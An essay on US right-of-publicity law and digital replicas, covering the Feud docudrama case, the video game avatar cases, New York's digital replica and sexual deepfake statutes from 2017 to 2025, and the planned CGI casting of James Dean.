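Pornographic face-swaps were fairly easy to legislate against because few people defend them. Drama is harder to regulate because films and series about real people need realistic portrayals, and their writers invent much of the dialogue. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), the California Court of Appeal decided how much control a living actress has over such a portrayal. The two sides disagreed about whether an accurate likeness gets less free-speech protection than an inaccurate one. That question matters for face-swap software, which produces very accurate likenesses, although nobody in the case had used a computer to copy de Havilland's face.

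### Seventeen minutes of *Feud*

In March 2017 the FX network premiered *Feud: Bette and Joan*, an eight-part series about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Its theme was that the men who ran Hollywood had set the two actresses against each other for profit. Catherine Zeta-Jones played Davis's friend Olivia de Havilland for just under 17 of the series' 392 minutes. Her scenes showed de Havilland talking with Davis and giving an interview at the 1978 Academy Awards. The writers invented the interview so that someone could guide viewers through the story.

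De Havilland, who was living in Paris, sued on June 30, 2017, the day before her 101st birthday. She brought publicity claims under section 3344 and California common law, along with a false light claim, and asked for damages, FX's profits and an order to stop the broadcasts. FX did not dispute that she had never given permission. She said she had given no such interview and had never called her sister, the actress Joan Fontaine, a "bitch," as her character did. She had called her "Dragon Lady" in a 2016 interview. She also objected to a joke about Frank Sinatra's drinking.

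De Havilland's expert valued the rights FX had used at $1.38 million to $2.1 million, or at least $84,000 for each minute Zeta-Jones was on screen. Two men with long careers in entertainment swore that producers normally got consent before portraying a well-known living person. FX answered with a statement from Crawford's grandson, whom a child actor played in the series. He said nobody had paid the family and that seeing himself portrayed was "a wonderful surprise."

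FX filed an anti-SLAPP motion, so de Havilland had to show early on that she would probably win. In September 2017 the trial judge ruled that she had done so. Because FX had admitted that it wanted her character to seem as real as possible, the judge found "nothing transformative" about the series. On the false light claim, the judge thought viewers might take de Havilland for a gossip who talked about her sister in vulgar terms. FX appealed, and the court expedited the appeal because of her age, according to *The de Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC Appeal*, an account by the law firm CDAS.

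### The Three Stooges test

The word "transformative" came from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Gary Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts without asking the company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights. The court agreed that his drawing was an expressive work and that artists keep their First Amendment protection when they sell their art, even on a T-shirt. But it ruled against him, and he owed the company his $75,000 in profits plus $150,000 for its legal fees.

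The court borrowed an idea from copyright's fair use doctrine to separate protected art from mere merchandise. Under its transformative use test, judges look at whether the artist has added significant creative elements to the celebrity's likeness. The artist wins if the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work, and the celebrity wins if it is "the very sum and substance of the work in question." In a close case, judges can also consider whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the artist generally wins. If it does, the work may still be transformative for other reasons.

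The test does not consider artistic quality, so a crude lampoon can pass it even though Saderup's beautifully drawn portrait failed. The court's reasoning was partly economic. A faithful portrait competes with the company's own products, but a fan who wants a picture of the Stooges is unlikely to buy a grotesque parody instead, so the parody takes little of the company's licensing income.

The test is easy to apply to a work like the comic book in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), which turned the rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into the half-worm "Autumn brothers." The California Supreme Court protected the comic. The test is much harder to apply to a biographical drama, where the actors are supposed to resemble the people they play. The trial judge in de Havilland's case treated that resemblance as decisive. But the *Comedy III* opinion lists factual reporting and fictionalized portrayal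 among the creative contributions that can make a work transformative, so a work can qualify without distorting anyone.

### The reversal

On March 26, 2018, the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge on every claim. It questioned whether section 3344 applied, since a television drama may not be a "product" or "merchandise," but left that open because it thought the First Amendment protected *Feud* in any event. The court relied on a 1979 case over a fictionalized television film about Rudolph Valentino, in which a majority of the California Supreme Court's justices agreed that producers could invent scenes about a real star, even for profit. It also relied on a 2016 decision that protected the film *The Hurt Locker* against claims by a soldier who said its hero was based on him.

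Evidence of industry custom did not help de Havilland, because the court held that the Constitution does not require producers to buy life rights. Producers buy them to get someone's memories or to avoid a lawsuit. The court also rejected her argument that the interview scenes amounted to an endorsement of the series, which would imply that every real person portrayed in a docudrama endorses it.

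The court also held that *Feud* passed the transformative use test. The de Havilland role took up about 4.2% of the series, so her likeness was one of its raw materials. The value of the series came from its writers, director and cast, and there was no evidence that people had watched it for the de Havilland character.

Her false light claim failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The judges doubted that viewers take a docudrama as literal fact. They had watched the whole series and found its portrait of her "overwhelmingly positive," and they did not think that showing an actress giving an interview at the Oscars would harm her reputation. They also thought "bitch" would leave viewers with much the same impression as "dragon lady."

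As a public figure, de Havilland also had to prove that FX knew it was conveying something false about her or was reckless about whether it was false. Her lawyers said this was obvious because the writers knew the interview had never happened. The court replied that all fiction is knowingly false, so by that reasoning anyone who wrote a novel about a real person would be acting with malice. She would have had to show that FX meant viewers to take something damaging about her as fact, or recklessly ignored the likelihood that they would.

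The court said the trial judge's ruling had put writers in a "Catch-22" because they would face a publicity suit if they portrayed someone accurately and a false light suit if they made things up. This is the best argument in the opinion, and it is hard to see how de Havilland could have answered it. The court ordered her to pay FX's legal fees, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2019.

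The decision binds only California's trial courts. A New York appeals court had let a publicity claim over a docudrama go ahead in 2017, and *Feud* came up in that state's debate over a digital replica bill.

### Why accurate avatars lost

Video game companies had already made the same free-speech argument about accurate likenesses and had mostly lost. The rock band No Doubt let Activision scan its members for the game *Band Hero*, but the game also let players make the band's avatars perform other artists' songs, which the band had not agreed to. In *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing* (2011), another panel of the California Court of Appeal rejected Activision's First Amendment defense because the avatars were exact copies of the musicians doing what they were famous for, even on a fantastical stage.

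Two federal appeals courts reached similar results in 2013, each by two votes to one. The plaintiffs were former college quarterbacks, Ryan Hart in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and Sam Keller in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation*. Electronic Arts left the athletes' names out of its college football games but copied details such as their jersey numbers, height and weight. In its defense, the company pointed to the rest of the games, including the stadiums, the commentary and the users' freedom to alter the players. The majorities rejected this defense because the avatars were still recognizably Hart and Keller, playing college football. The company stopped making the games after that year's edition and revived them in 2024 with athletes it had paid.

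These courts and the *Feud* court asked different questions. In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), law professors Post and Rothman describe the approach in the football cases as an unacknowledged variation on the California test. The majorities judged whether the athlete's own identity had been transformed, while the dissenting judges considered whether the game as a whole was transformative. *Feud* would have failed the majorities' version, since Zeta-Jones was trying to resemble de Havilland. The football games would probably have passed the version used in *Feud*, because each quarterback was one of thousands of players and made up far less than 4.2% of the product.

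The Court of Appeal hinted at another distinction when it listed video games with T-shirts and greeting cards as "products and merchandise." That distinction is weak, because the U.S. Supreme Court had held in 2011 that video games get the same First Amendment protection as books and films. Game makers have also won some of these cases. Post and Rothman note that in 2014 a California court dismissed a suit by Manuel Noriega, the former dictator of Panama, over his appearance in a video game.

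A better explanation is that the avatars sang and played football, the activities that had made the plaintiffs famous, while de Havilland's character mostly talked about Hollywood. The avatar cases therefore resembled *Zacchini*, in which a television station broadcast a human cannonball's whole act. Even this distinction has limits, because a film about a singer has to include some singing.

Actors saw early on that the football cases could affect them. Their union, the Screen Actors Guild, told the court in Keller's case that allowing such avatars could be "ruinous" to performers' careers. At the hearing, Judge Jay Bybee asked whether a win for Electronic Arts would also let a film studio digitally recreate Tom Cruise's performance from *Top Gun*. A federal court in California later applied the test to Reface, a face-swap app.

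### Critics on the winning side

Some of the sharpest criticism of the *Feud* decision came from supporters of FX. Law professors Jennifer Rothman, Rebecca Tushnet and Tyler Ochoa had all joined a brief supporting the network. In *First Amendment Protects Use of Olivia de Havilland in FEUD Docudrama*, Rothman (2018) called the result a resounding victory. She highlighted the court's doubt about whether section 3344 covers films and series at all, and the professors' concerns in their brief that the transformative use test is vague.

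Tushnet, who had already criticized the test in *A Mask That Eats into the Face* (2015), was much less pleased. The court had written that the test makes sense for "tangible personal property" such as T-shirts but is difficult to apply to films. In *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*, Tushnet (2018) called this nonsense, because books and DVDs are tangible property too, and prints and T-shirts are also protected speech. She noted that the court apparently accepted the first half of its Catch-22, being sued for an accurate portrayal, when the defendant was someone like Saderup who drew pictures. She also worried about how much the court had made of de Havilland's small role, because if the 4.2% figure was what saved *Feud*, a film about one person might not be protected.

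Ochoa, in *Realistic Docudramas Don't Violate California Publicity Rights*, agreed that a character's drawing power should not matter. He would allow liability only for defamatory lies presented as truth, such as a Clint Eastwood interview that the *National Enquirer* invented and ran as news. He also found it odd that California's law on dead celebrities expressly exempted film and television dramas, while section 3344, which covers the living, did not. The heirs of Davis and Crawford, the subjects of the series, therefore could not sue under the statute, but de Havilland, a supporting character, could. Ochoa suspected that nobody would make a series about de Havilland's feud with Fontaine until de Havilland was dead, and he urged the legislature to extend the exemption to portrayals of the living.

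Tushnet's worry about single-subject films is reasonable given the opinion's discussion of transformative use. But the court's other ground is safer for filmmakers, because in the 1979 case the justices protected a film about Valentino without measuring how much of it was about him.

According to Tushnet's (2018) *Right of Publicity panel, Abrams Institute for Freedom of Expression*, Rothman argued that the problem began before this case, when courts started to treat publicity as a transferable right and therefore as a kind of intellectual property. The analogy led them to give free-speech defenses less weight. In *Comedy III*, for example, the court compared Saderup's drawing to copying and balanced the First Amendment against the Stooges' investment in their fame. Lemley (2019), a Stanford law professor, agreed that the right had grown too broad but doubted that its origins in privacy law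 would help to shrink it. He replied that the old privacy right was also a property right, and that its history is "not encouraging" for anyone who wants strong First Amendment limits.

### Four interests instead of one

Post and Rothman argued in 2020 that publicity law forbids using someone's identity but does not specify the harm. Courts then look for a single free-speech test to cover very different injuries, and they contradict one another. Post and Rothman proposed that judges first identify which of four interests the plaintiff is defending. Their proposal does not depend on which side is right about the history.

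Post and Rothman distinguish four interests that a right of publicity claim may protect. The first is the value of a performance, as in *Zacchini*. The second is the commercial value of a person's identity, which a defendant can harm by making people think she endorsed something, by reducing the market value of her image, or by using her in advertising without paying. The third is control over how others use one's identity, which Post and Rothman connect with personal autonomy. The fourth is dignity, for which they would require a use that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Judges would then weigh the interest against the kind of speech involved. Films, books and news belong to what Post and Rothman call public discourse and get the strongest protection, while advertising and merchandise get less.

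Post and Rothman's scheme sorts the earlier cases fairly well. The No Doubt musicians had a performance claim because Activision had reused recordings of their movements. If it had hired other musicians to imitate them, the band would have had only a claim for commercial value. De Havilland had no performance claim because FX used nothing she had performed. Post and Rothman cite her suit as one that may really have been about control, and they warn that a broad right of control could severely restrict the flow of information. They admit that their scheme still requires hard judgments, but it explains the different results better than the percentage of screen time does.

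### The same scene with her own face

Suppose FX had trained face-swap software on de Havilland's old films and used it to put her face on Zeta-Jones in the invented 1978 interview. The script, the voice and the running time would have stayed the same.

Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a face swap would change little. The series would still be a docudrama, the role would still be 4.2% of it, and the series' value would still come mostly from other people's work. De Havilland would have a stronger case if FX had advertised her return to the screen, because she could then argue that her face attracted viewers. Under the approach in the football cases, she would probably win, because the likeness would be exact and would show her acting on screen, which is what made her famous.

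Under Post and Rothman's scheme, the answer is less certain. They would find a violation of the performance right only when someone derives the new performance from the plaintiff's real one. A studio could be liable to Cruise for digitally reworking his *Top Gun* footage for a sequel, but not for hiring an imitator. A face-swap falls somewhere in between, because the face would come from de Havilland's films and the movement, timing and expression from Zeta-Jones. De Havilland could argue that FX had made a new performance out of recordings of her old ones, and FX could answer that nothing she had performed was left in the scene. If an artist had modeled the same face by hand, without using her footage, she would have no performance claim, even if viewers could not tell the difference.

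The owner of her old films might also have a copyright defense. Post and Rothman acknowledge that federal copyright law can override an actor's performance claim against the owner of the footage, and that reusing footage to create a new performance raises difficult questions.

She could also claim for commercial value. In the Cruise example, they expect that claim to fail unless viewers are confused about whether the actor took part or gave approval. Nobody who recognized Zeta-Jones would have thought that de Havilland was performing. With de Havilland's own face on screen, many viewers would assume that she had at least sold FX the rights. A clear notice that she had not would weaken the claim.

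The swap would help her most with false light. When one famous actress plays another, viewers can tell from the casting that they are watching a dramatization. The swap would remove that clue, and a short clip posted online could pass for real footage from 1978. She would still lose over the scene as written, because giving an interview at the Oscars is not offensive. But if the writers had her confess to something disgraceful she had never done, she would have a serious case against anyone who knowingly passed the clip off as real, and against FX if it had recklessly ignored the likelihood that viewers would believe it.

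## New York's digital replica bill, 2017 to 2020

An actress whose face appeared in a film she never made would have had to rely on court decisions about football games and charcoal drawings. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, wanted New York to pass a statute instead. It had campaigned in the state since the 1980s for a post-mortem right, which would let families stop others from using a dead performer's name and face to sell things, and in 2017 it extended the campaign to digital replicas. Film studios and their allies defeated the union twice before a law passed in 2020, and that law did much less about digital replicas than the union had asked for.

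### From A8155 to A8155-B

Assembly members Joseph Morelle and Helene Weinstein introduced the bill, A8155, on May 31, 2017, about six months before Motherboard found the Reddit user "deepfakes." The bill's definition of likeness covered paintings, models and recognizable gestures, but not digital replicas. The sponsors added digital replicas two weeks later, according to the official bill record, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8155B* (2017). The union also proposed narrowing the free-speech exceptions so that they would not cover uses that replaced a professional performance or replicated the activity that had made someone famous, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Letters Submitted in Opposition to Proposed New York Right of Publicity Bill*.

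The bill did not pass that year. On June 5, 2018, with about two weeks left in the session, the sponsors replaced nearly all of it with a new text, A8155-B. Living people would keep New York's existing privacy right, which ends at death. Everyone would also get a separate right of publicity, a form of property that the owner could sell or leave to heirs. It would last until forty years after death. The text exempted news programs, books, films, art and parody from the new right.

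Digital replicas had separate rules, and those exemptions did not apply to them. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2017) defined a digital replica as a "computer-generated or electronic reproduction" that realistically depicts the likeness or voice of a living or dead person. The bill barred using one without consent in a scripted film, recording or play if the maker intended to give, and did give, "the clear impression" that the person was playing a fictional character and doing what he or she was known for. Similar rules for musical performances and athletes would have covered games like the ones that used Ryan Hart and Sam Keller. The shorter list of exceptions for replicas covered parody, satire, commentary and criticism, works of political, public interest or newsworthy value, documentaries and similar works, and trivial uses.

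Another clause forbade using a replica in an "audiovisual pornographic work" without consent. It had no exceptions, and the bill did not define "pornographic." The clause was poorly suited to the videos that had prompted it, because it applied only if the maker intended to create the impression that the person was performing, and succeeded. A man who posted a face-swap in a forum named for fakes could have argued that he did not intend to create that impression and that nobody there was fooled.

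The Assembly passed A8155-B by 131 votes to 9 on June 18, thirteen days after the rewrite, according to LegiScan's *NY A08155*. The Senate referred it to its Rules Committee and adjourned three days later without voting on it.

### Heath Ledger as a pirate

SAG-AFTRA's campaign was about consent and pay. Rebecca Damon, the president of its New York local, asked members to call their legislators and "stop the zombie apocalypse," meaning holograms and digital recreations of performers who had never agreed to them. Gabrielle Carteris, the union's national president, made the argument more fully in a June 2019 op-ed, SAG-AFTRA's *Malicious pornographic deepfakes aren't just 'free speech'*. Carteris wrote that a producer could insert an actor into a film without paying, and that a hologram company could put a dead singer in front of a sold-out hall without consulting the widow. The Lohan decision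 had recognized that a computer-made figure could be a "portrait," but performers would need years of expensive lawsuits to find out how much protection that gave them.

Carteris also accused the studios of hypocrisy. She argued that Warner Bros. would send a cease-and-desist letter to anyone who used the character Wonder Woman without permission, yet the studios wanted the bill to give Gal Gadot, who plays the character, no remedy if someone put her face into a sex scene. The argument was effective but not quite fair, because copyright in Wonder Woman is subject to fair use and the studios were objecting mainly to the bill's definitions and exceptions.

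In remarks reported by the entertainment site mxdwn, Jeffrey Bennett, the union's deputy general counsel, explained which uses of digital replicas the union would accept. The union thought it "would be perfectly fine" for a filmmaker to use a digital Heath Ledger, the Australian actor who died in 2008, in place of an actor in a biographical film about him, since such a film has to depict him. But casting a recreated Ledger as the next Captain Jack Sparrow in a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, a role many living actors could play, "would threaten actors' livelihood."

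The example is a good argument for requiring consent but a weaker one for protecting jobs. If Ledger's heirs can refuse the pirate role, they can also accept it, and a living actor would still lose the work. Bennett conceded that this "could be an issue," but said the union's priority was that its performer should be the one who says yes or no.

### The letters of June 2018

The New York legislature received dozens of letters opposing A8155-B within a week of the rewrite. Rothman (2018), in *New York Legislature Deluged with Letters Opposing Right Of Publicity Bill*, listed as opponents Disney, Warner Brothers, Viacom, NBCUniversal, CBS, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), broadcasters, magazine publishers, Getty Images, the video game industry's association and several law professors. EFF's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2018) noted that EFF and the MPAA disagree on many other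 policies.

Disney wrote that the bill would make it harder for companies like it "to tell stories about real people and events," according to RightsTech's *Face Off*. NBCUniversal complained that replicas were an unprecedented category and that legislators had "scant time left in the session" to consider them. The complaint was reasonable, since the text was less than two weeks old and had never had a hearing. Lisa Pitney, Disney's vice president of government relations, accepted that the replica and sexual-content provisions were "presumably well-intended" but called their language vague, and the MPAA objected that "pornographic works" was undefined, according to Hornet's *Disney Is Opposing a New York Law Forbidding the Creation of Deepfakes*.

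Biographical films were the studios' main worry. Such films normally show people doing what they are known for, such as an actor acting or a quarterback playing football. Rothman (2018), in *New York Right of Publicity Bill Resurrected Again*, thought the replica clause might therefore reach these films even when another actor played the part. That seems unlikely, because the bill required a computer-generated or electronic reproduction of the real person. Media Coalition's *Memo in Opposition to New York Assembly Bill A08155-b*, written for publishers, booksellers and film and game companies, raised a more realistic concern, that a biography using computer images to recreate part of the story would count as a replica. The exception mentioned documentaries, "regardless of the degree of fictionalization," but not dramas. Since Bennett, too, thought a film about Ledger should be lawful, the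 drafters could have fixed this by stating that such films were allowed.

The New York State Broadcasters Association's *Memo in Opposition to Right of Publicity Bill A. 8155-B* (2018) warned that stations might need each performer's written consent on top of their copyright licenses, since any record on the radio could fairly be called an "electronic reproduction" of a singer's voice. It also noted that the bill did not require a dead person to have lived in New York, so the estates of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin could one day register there and threaten local stations.

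The critics were right about the pornography clause. Shubha Ghosh (2018), a law professor at Syracuse University, observed that it made no allowance for news reporting or commentary. EFF and the Media Coalition pointed out that "pornographic," unlike "obscene," has no settled legal meaning. EFF worried about films about real people that include sexual scenes, such as *Milk* and *Behind the Candelabra*. Both films used actors and would probably have been safe, but a producer who wanted to use digital effects in such a scene could not have known in advance what the clause forbade.

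William McGeveran (2018), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Statement in Opposition to Bill A8155-b* that sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law and the federal law of false endorsement already did nearly everything the bill was meant to do. He opened by warning that the bill might outlaw or at least discourage series like *Feud*, even though Olivia de Havilland had just lost her California case over the series. The warning about *Feud* itself is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, because the new right exempted fictional television and nobody had made a digital replica of de Havilland.

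McGeveran's better argument was that a new right would make cease-and-desist letters more frightening, even if its exceptions were perfect. Celebrities and estates send these letters to parodists and critics, who often give in because they cannot afford to contest the claim in court. McGeveran recommended that legislators study *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), in which the Second Circuit asked whether the use of a person's identity had some artistic relevance to an expressive work and, if so, whether the work explicitly misled people about that person's involvement or authorization.

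Supporters replied that the opponents had not read the bill. *Observations about New York's Assembly Bill A.8155B* (2018), a post on a website devoted to the right of publicity, reprinted the bill's long list of speech exceptions and called accuracy "the first casualty" of the fight. But the list's opening words, which the post also reprinted, made the exceptions subject to the separate rules on replicas and pornography that the studios had attacked.

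### Who could own an actor's face

Rothman's most serious objection was that A8155-B would have made a living person's right of publicity "freely transferable," so someone else could own it. Rothman warned that a celebrity's creditors could take the right in a bankruptcy and that an ex-spouse could claim a share of it in a divorce. A manager could demand it from a beginner in return for representation, and an online service could hide a transfer in its terms. In an essay for The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Rothman compared the proposal to the film *The Congress*, in which a studio called Miramount owns the actress Robin Wright. Miramount could own Wright only if the law let her identity be transferred, and the actors' own union was lobbying for such a law.

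Bennett answered that "all we are talking about is licenses." A license lets a company use an actor's face on agreed terms while the actor keeps ownership, whereas a transfer makes someone else the owner. A8155-B allowed both, since it listed contracts, gifts and trusts, as well as licenses, as ways of conveying the right. The sponsors evidently saw the danger for children, because they barred parents from assigning a child's right. Rothman asked why an eighteen-year-old should have no such protection.

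Supporters pointed to California, where the right was already transferable and most of these harms had not occurred. The few court cases settle little. The family of Ron Goldman, whom a civil jury had found O.J. Simpson liable for killing, tried to take Simpson's right of publicity to help satisfy the $33.5 million in damages. The judge refused, warning against turning "a man into a commodity." A claim on behalf of Bing Crosby's first wife to a share of his publicity rights failed in 2014 because it came too late, so the court never decided whether a spouse could own a share. Judges may well protect people from creditors and former spouses, but they can do less for a young singer who signs away her likeness to get a record deal, because she agreed to it and may never be able to afford a lawsuit.

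Rothman and EFF also raised concerns about estate tax. If a dead star's likeness is valuable property, it can add to the tax the heirs owe. They may then have to license the likeness to pay it, even if they wanted the right so that they could refuse every offer.

### The failure of 2019 and the deal of 2020

Weinstein and Senator Diane Savino tried again in 2019 with A5605 and S5959. Rothman (2019), in *New York Reintroduces Right of Publicity Bill with Dueling Versions*, saw promising improvements in the Senate's text but thought it suffered from "many cooks in the kitchen" and was unusually hard to follow. In June the Assembly adopted an almost identical text. Media Coalition's *New York Assembly Bill 05605A and Senate Bill 05959A* found that the pornography clause now had an exception for some news and commentary and for a "legitimate purpose," which it also considered vague.

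According to SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, the bill still covered, among other things, performances in films and video games, cloned voices in audiobooks, athletes in sports games, hologram concerts, and digital nudity in mainstream films. The guide listed unauthorized biographies and biopics as exempt. The same opponents still objected. Rothman (2019), in *Letters and Statements of Opposition Filed*, reported that the MPAA, EFF, the Association of American Publishers, the Entertainment Software Association and the Authors Guild signed a joint statement against the bills. The legislature adjourned without a final vote.

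The union, the studios' association (by then called the MPA) and other groups negotiated the bill that passed, according to the Center for Art Law's *The New York Publicity Bill*. In March 2020, the trusts and estates lawyers of the New York State Bar Association (2020) opposed a Senate version. Rothman (2020), in *New York Reintroduces Much Improved Postmortem Right of Publicity Bill*, thought the text that appeared in July was much better. That month the Senate passed the bill 60 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 140 to 1, SAG-AFTRA told its members. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it as S5959-D on November 30, 2020.

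The bill passed easily because the sponsors had dropped most of what people objected to. Apart from sexual depictions, the new law dealt with the dead. Sections 50 and 51 stayed the same for living people, whose identities did not become transferable property. The sponsors also dropped the separate replica right for athletes and gave nothing to the estates of people who had lived outside New York. Living actors got no new claim against a studio that put their faces on stand-ins in ordinary dramatic roles, although this had been one of the union's main demands in 2018.

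### What section 50-f gave the dead

The main part of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2019) became section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, which distinguishes "deceased personalities" from "deceased performers." A deceased personality is anyone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died. A deceased performer is someone who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Both must have had their permanent home in New York when they died.

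Personalities get an ordinary post-mortem right, similar to one California already had. Using the person's identity on products or in advertising requires consent from whoever holds the rights. Books, plays, films, art, news and satire are exempt, unless the use inside the work is so directly connected with a product that it amounts to an advertisement.

The digital replica rule protects only performers. As enacted in 2020, it defined a replica as a new, computer-generated performance, in a newly created recording or audiovisual work, that the person did not give. The performance had to be so realistic that "a reasonable observer would believe" it was by that person "and no other individual." The definition excluded remastered recordings and singers who merely sound like someone else, which resolved the broadcasters' concern about radio.

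The reasonable observer test created a new difficulty for films using dead stars. A reasonable person may know that a star who died ten years ago did not perform in a new film. A producer could argue that the law applied less to stars whose deaths were well known, because viewers were less likely to believe they had performed. The heirs could answer that the observer should judge only what is on the screen. The 2020 text did not settle whether the observer's knowledge of the death counted.

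Even a perfect replica was unlawful only if it was used as a fictional character in a scripted audiovisual work or for a live performance of music. The producer was liable if no one with the rights had consented and the use was "likely to deceive the public into thinking it was authorized." A use did not count as deceptive if the producer put a conspicuous notice that it was unauthorized in the credits and in any related advertisement that showed the replica.

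A studio could have cast an actor as a pirate without the family's consent, Bennett's example of what "wouldn't be OK", and avoided liability in New York by stating in the credits that the family had not agreed. The compromise protected audiences from a false impression, much as *Rogers* does, but it did not give the family a veto. The law described a notice in the credits of a scripted work. A concert has no credits, so promoters of hologram concerts would have had to persuade a court that their audience knew the family had not agreed.

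The exceptions for replicas followed Bennett's distinction between Ledger as himself and Ledger as someone else. They covered parody, satire, commentary and criticism, works of political or newsworthy value, and documentaries, docudramas and historical or biographical works, however fictionalized. They also covered any portrayal of a dead performer as himself or herself, except in a live musical performance. Without that limit, almost every hologram concert would have been exempt, because the dead singer nearly always appears as herself.

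A successful claimant under section 50-f gets $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use that are not already included in the damages. The rule for proving profits is the same as in California. Punitive damages are possible, but the section does not provide for attorney's fees, so a small estate may not find a good case worth bringing.

Heirs must also register their claim with New York's secretary of state, who posts it online, and they cannot sue over anything that happened before they registered. If a performer left no will, relatives holding at least 51% of the rights can enforce them for all the holders. The rights end if the performer transferred them to no one and left no heirs. Rothman's warning about managers still applies in part, because the law upholds contracts in which a performer assigned these rights while alive.

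The clause that confines the law to acts in New York may cause trouble, because it also limits liability to using someone on products or services, or in advertising or selling them. Read literally, that could exclude the film roles that the replica rule was written to cover, since the *Feud* court had doubted that a television drama is a "product" under California's statute. A studio's lawyers would certainly argue for this reading, but a judge would probably avoid it because it would leave half the law without effect.

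### The cutoff in May 2021

The law's final section delayed it until the 180th day after it became law and limited it to living people and those "who died on or after such date." It therefore protects far fewer dead celebrities than the union's talk of zombie holograms suggested. The 180th day after November 30, 2020 was May 29, 2021, which is the effective date given in Brooklyn Law School's *New York Gives Life to Post-Mortem Right of Publicity and Deters Deepfakes*.

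Section 50-f therefore covers an actor living in New York only if the actor dies on or after May 29, 2021, and the right lasts forty years after death. It does not cover Ledger, who died thirteen years before that date, or any star of Hollywood's golden age who was already dead by then. The earliest rights will expire at the end of May 2061, and until then the number of protected performers will only grow.

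### Section 52-c and sexual depictions

Living people gained most from the other part of the act, section 52-c. It lets people, famous or not, sue anyone who discloses or publishes sexually explicit material that uses digital technology to make them appear to do something they did not do. The defendant is liable if he or she knew or reasonably should have known that the person depicted had not consented.

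This section replaced the 2018 bill's undefined term "pornographic work." It covers material that shows the person nude or engaged in sexual conduct, and takes its definitions of sexual conduct and intimate parts from New York's penal law. It exempts reports of crimes and legal proceedings, matters of legitimate public concern, works of political or newsworthy value, and constitutionally protected commentary. Material is not newsworthy merely because the person shown is a public figure. These changes addressed nearly every objection that Ghosh, EFF and the Media Coalition had raised to the old clause.

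The act let a studio cast a dead actor if the credits carried a notice, but a forum user could not defend a pornographic face-swap by writing "fake" across it. The difference makes sense because the replica rule was about whether the public would think the actor's family had approved, while a pornographic face-swap humiliates the woman in it whether or not anyone believes it is real.

The consent rules show that the drafters also had film sets in mind. Consent is valid only if the performer signs an agreement in plain language that describes the explicit material and the work it will appear in. She can withdraw it within three business days, unless she had at least that long to review the agreement before signing or her lawyer, agent or manager also approved it in writing. An actress who agrees to let a studio use a digital body for her nude scene therefore gets some time to think, and the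 studio cannot rely on a vague clause in her general contract.

A court can order the material taken down and award compensation, punitive damages and attorney's fees. The victim must sue within three years of publication or within one year of when she discovered it or should have discovered it, whichever is later. Unlike the federal Take It Down Act, section 52-c does not require websites to remove material on request, and the legislature stated that it was not changing Section 230.

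### The end of the disclaimer

SAG-AFTRA soon considered the 2020 compromise on replicas too weak. In August 2025, Damon (2025) asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign S8391, arguing that the existing law forbade replicas only when they deceived the public and "did not require consent from the family." According to the law firm Golenbock, the sponsors of the companion Assembly bill argued that "anyone with a smartphone" could now make a replica. Hochul signed S8391 on December 11, 2025, together with a law that requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic, 2026, *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images*).

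The amendment removed the reasonable observer standard. A digital replica must now be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person, so it no longer matters that viewers know the actor is dead. Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note* indicates that the new definition also covers a real performance that someone has materially altered. That could matter for a face-swap film made from reworked footage of an actor, because a studio might have defended it under the 2020 wording as a performance the actor really gave.

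More importantly, a disclaimer no longer substitutes for consent. If an actor living in New York died in 2022, a studio that wants to cast a digital version of him as a pirate needs permission from whoever holds his rights, and cannot override a refusal by adding a notice to the credits. In 2025, SAG-AFTRA thus got for dead performers much of what it had asked for in 2018. By then it had negotiated a common framework with the studios, record labels and technology companies. Disney, one of the many companies that had opposed A8155-B, supported a federal bill based on that framework.

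The amendment also increased distributors' exposure to liability. The 2020 law had protected the owners and employees of advertising media unless someone had notified them that a use was unauthorized. Under S8391, a distributor that shows or sells a work containing an unlawful replica loses its protection if it learns that the replica is unauthorized and does not remove the work as soon as "technically and practically feasible," according to Mondaq's *New York State of Mind*. For a cinema chain or a streaming service that chooses its own films, this works much like notice and takedown. A website that hosts its users' videos will probably raise Section 230 as a defense. The *Ratermann* ruling on sections 50 and 51 may not extend to section 50-f, because that section calls its rights "property rights," and an estate could argue that this wording brings them within Section 230's exception.

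## James Dean and Peter Cushing: casting dead actors

In November 2019, with New York's digital replica bill stalled, Magic City Films announced that it had cast James Dean, who died in a car crash in 1955. *James Dean to Star in New Film 65 Years After He Died* (Morris, 2019) reports that Dean was to have the second lead in *Finding Jack*, a Vietnam War drama, and that his estate had given permission. SAG-AFTRA's lawyer had worried about a similar use of a dead actor, a digital Heath Ledger playing a pirate.

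### A fourth film for James Dean

The filmmakers planned to build Dean's whole body by computer from old footage and photographs and have another actor supply the voice, according to *Finding Jack*, a copy on the DVD Talk forum of the Hollywood Reporter article that broke the story. Dean had starred in only three films, and Anton Ernst, one of the directors, said the family regarded this one as "his fourth movie, a movie he never got to make." A producer who expected Dean to appear in 30% to 40% of the film told Variety that the relatives had read the script, according to *James Dean's Family Said to Be "Fully Supportive" of Actor's CGI Likeness* (2019).

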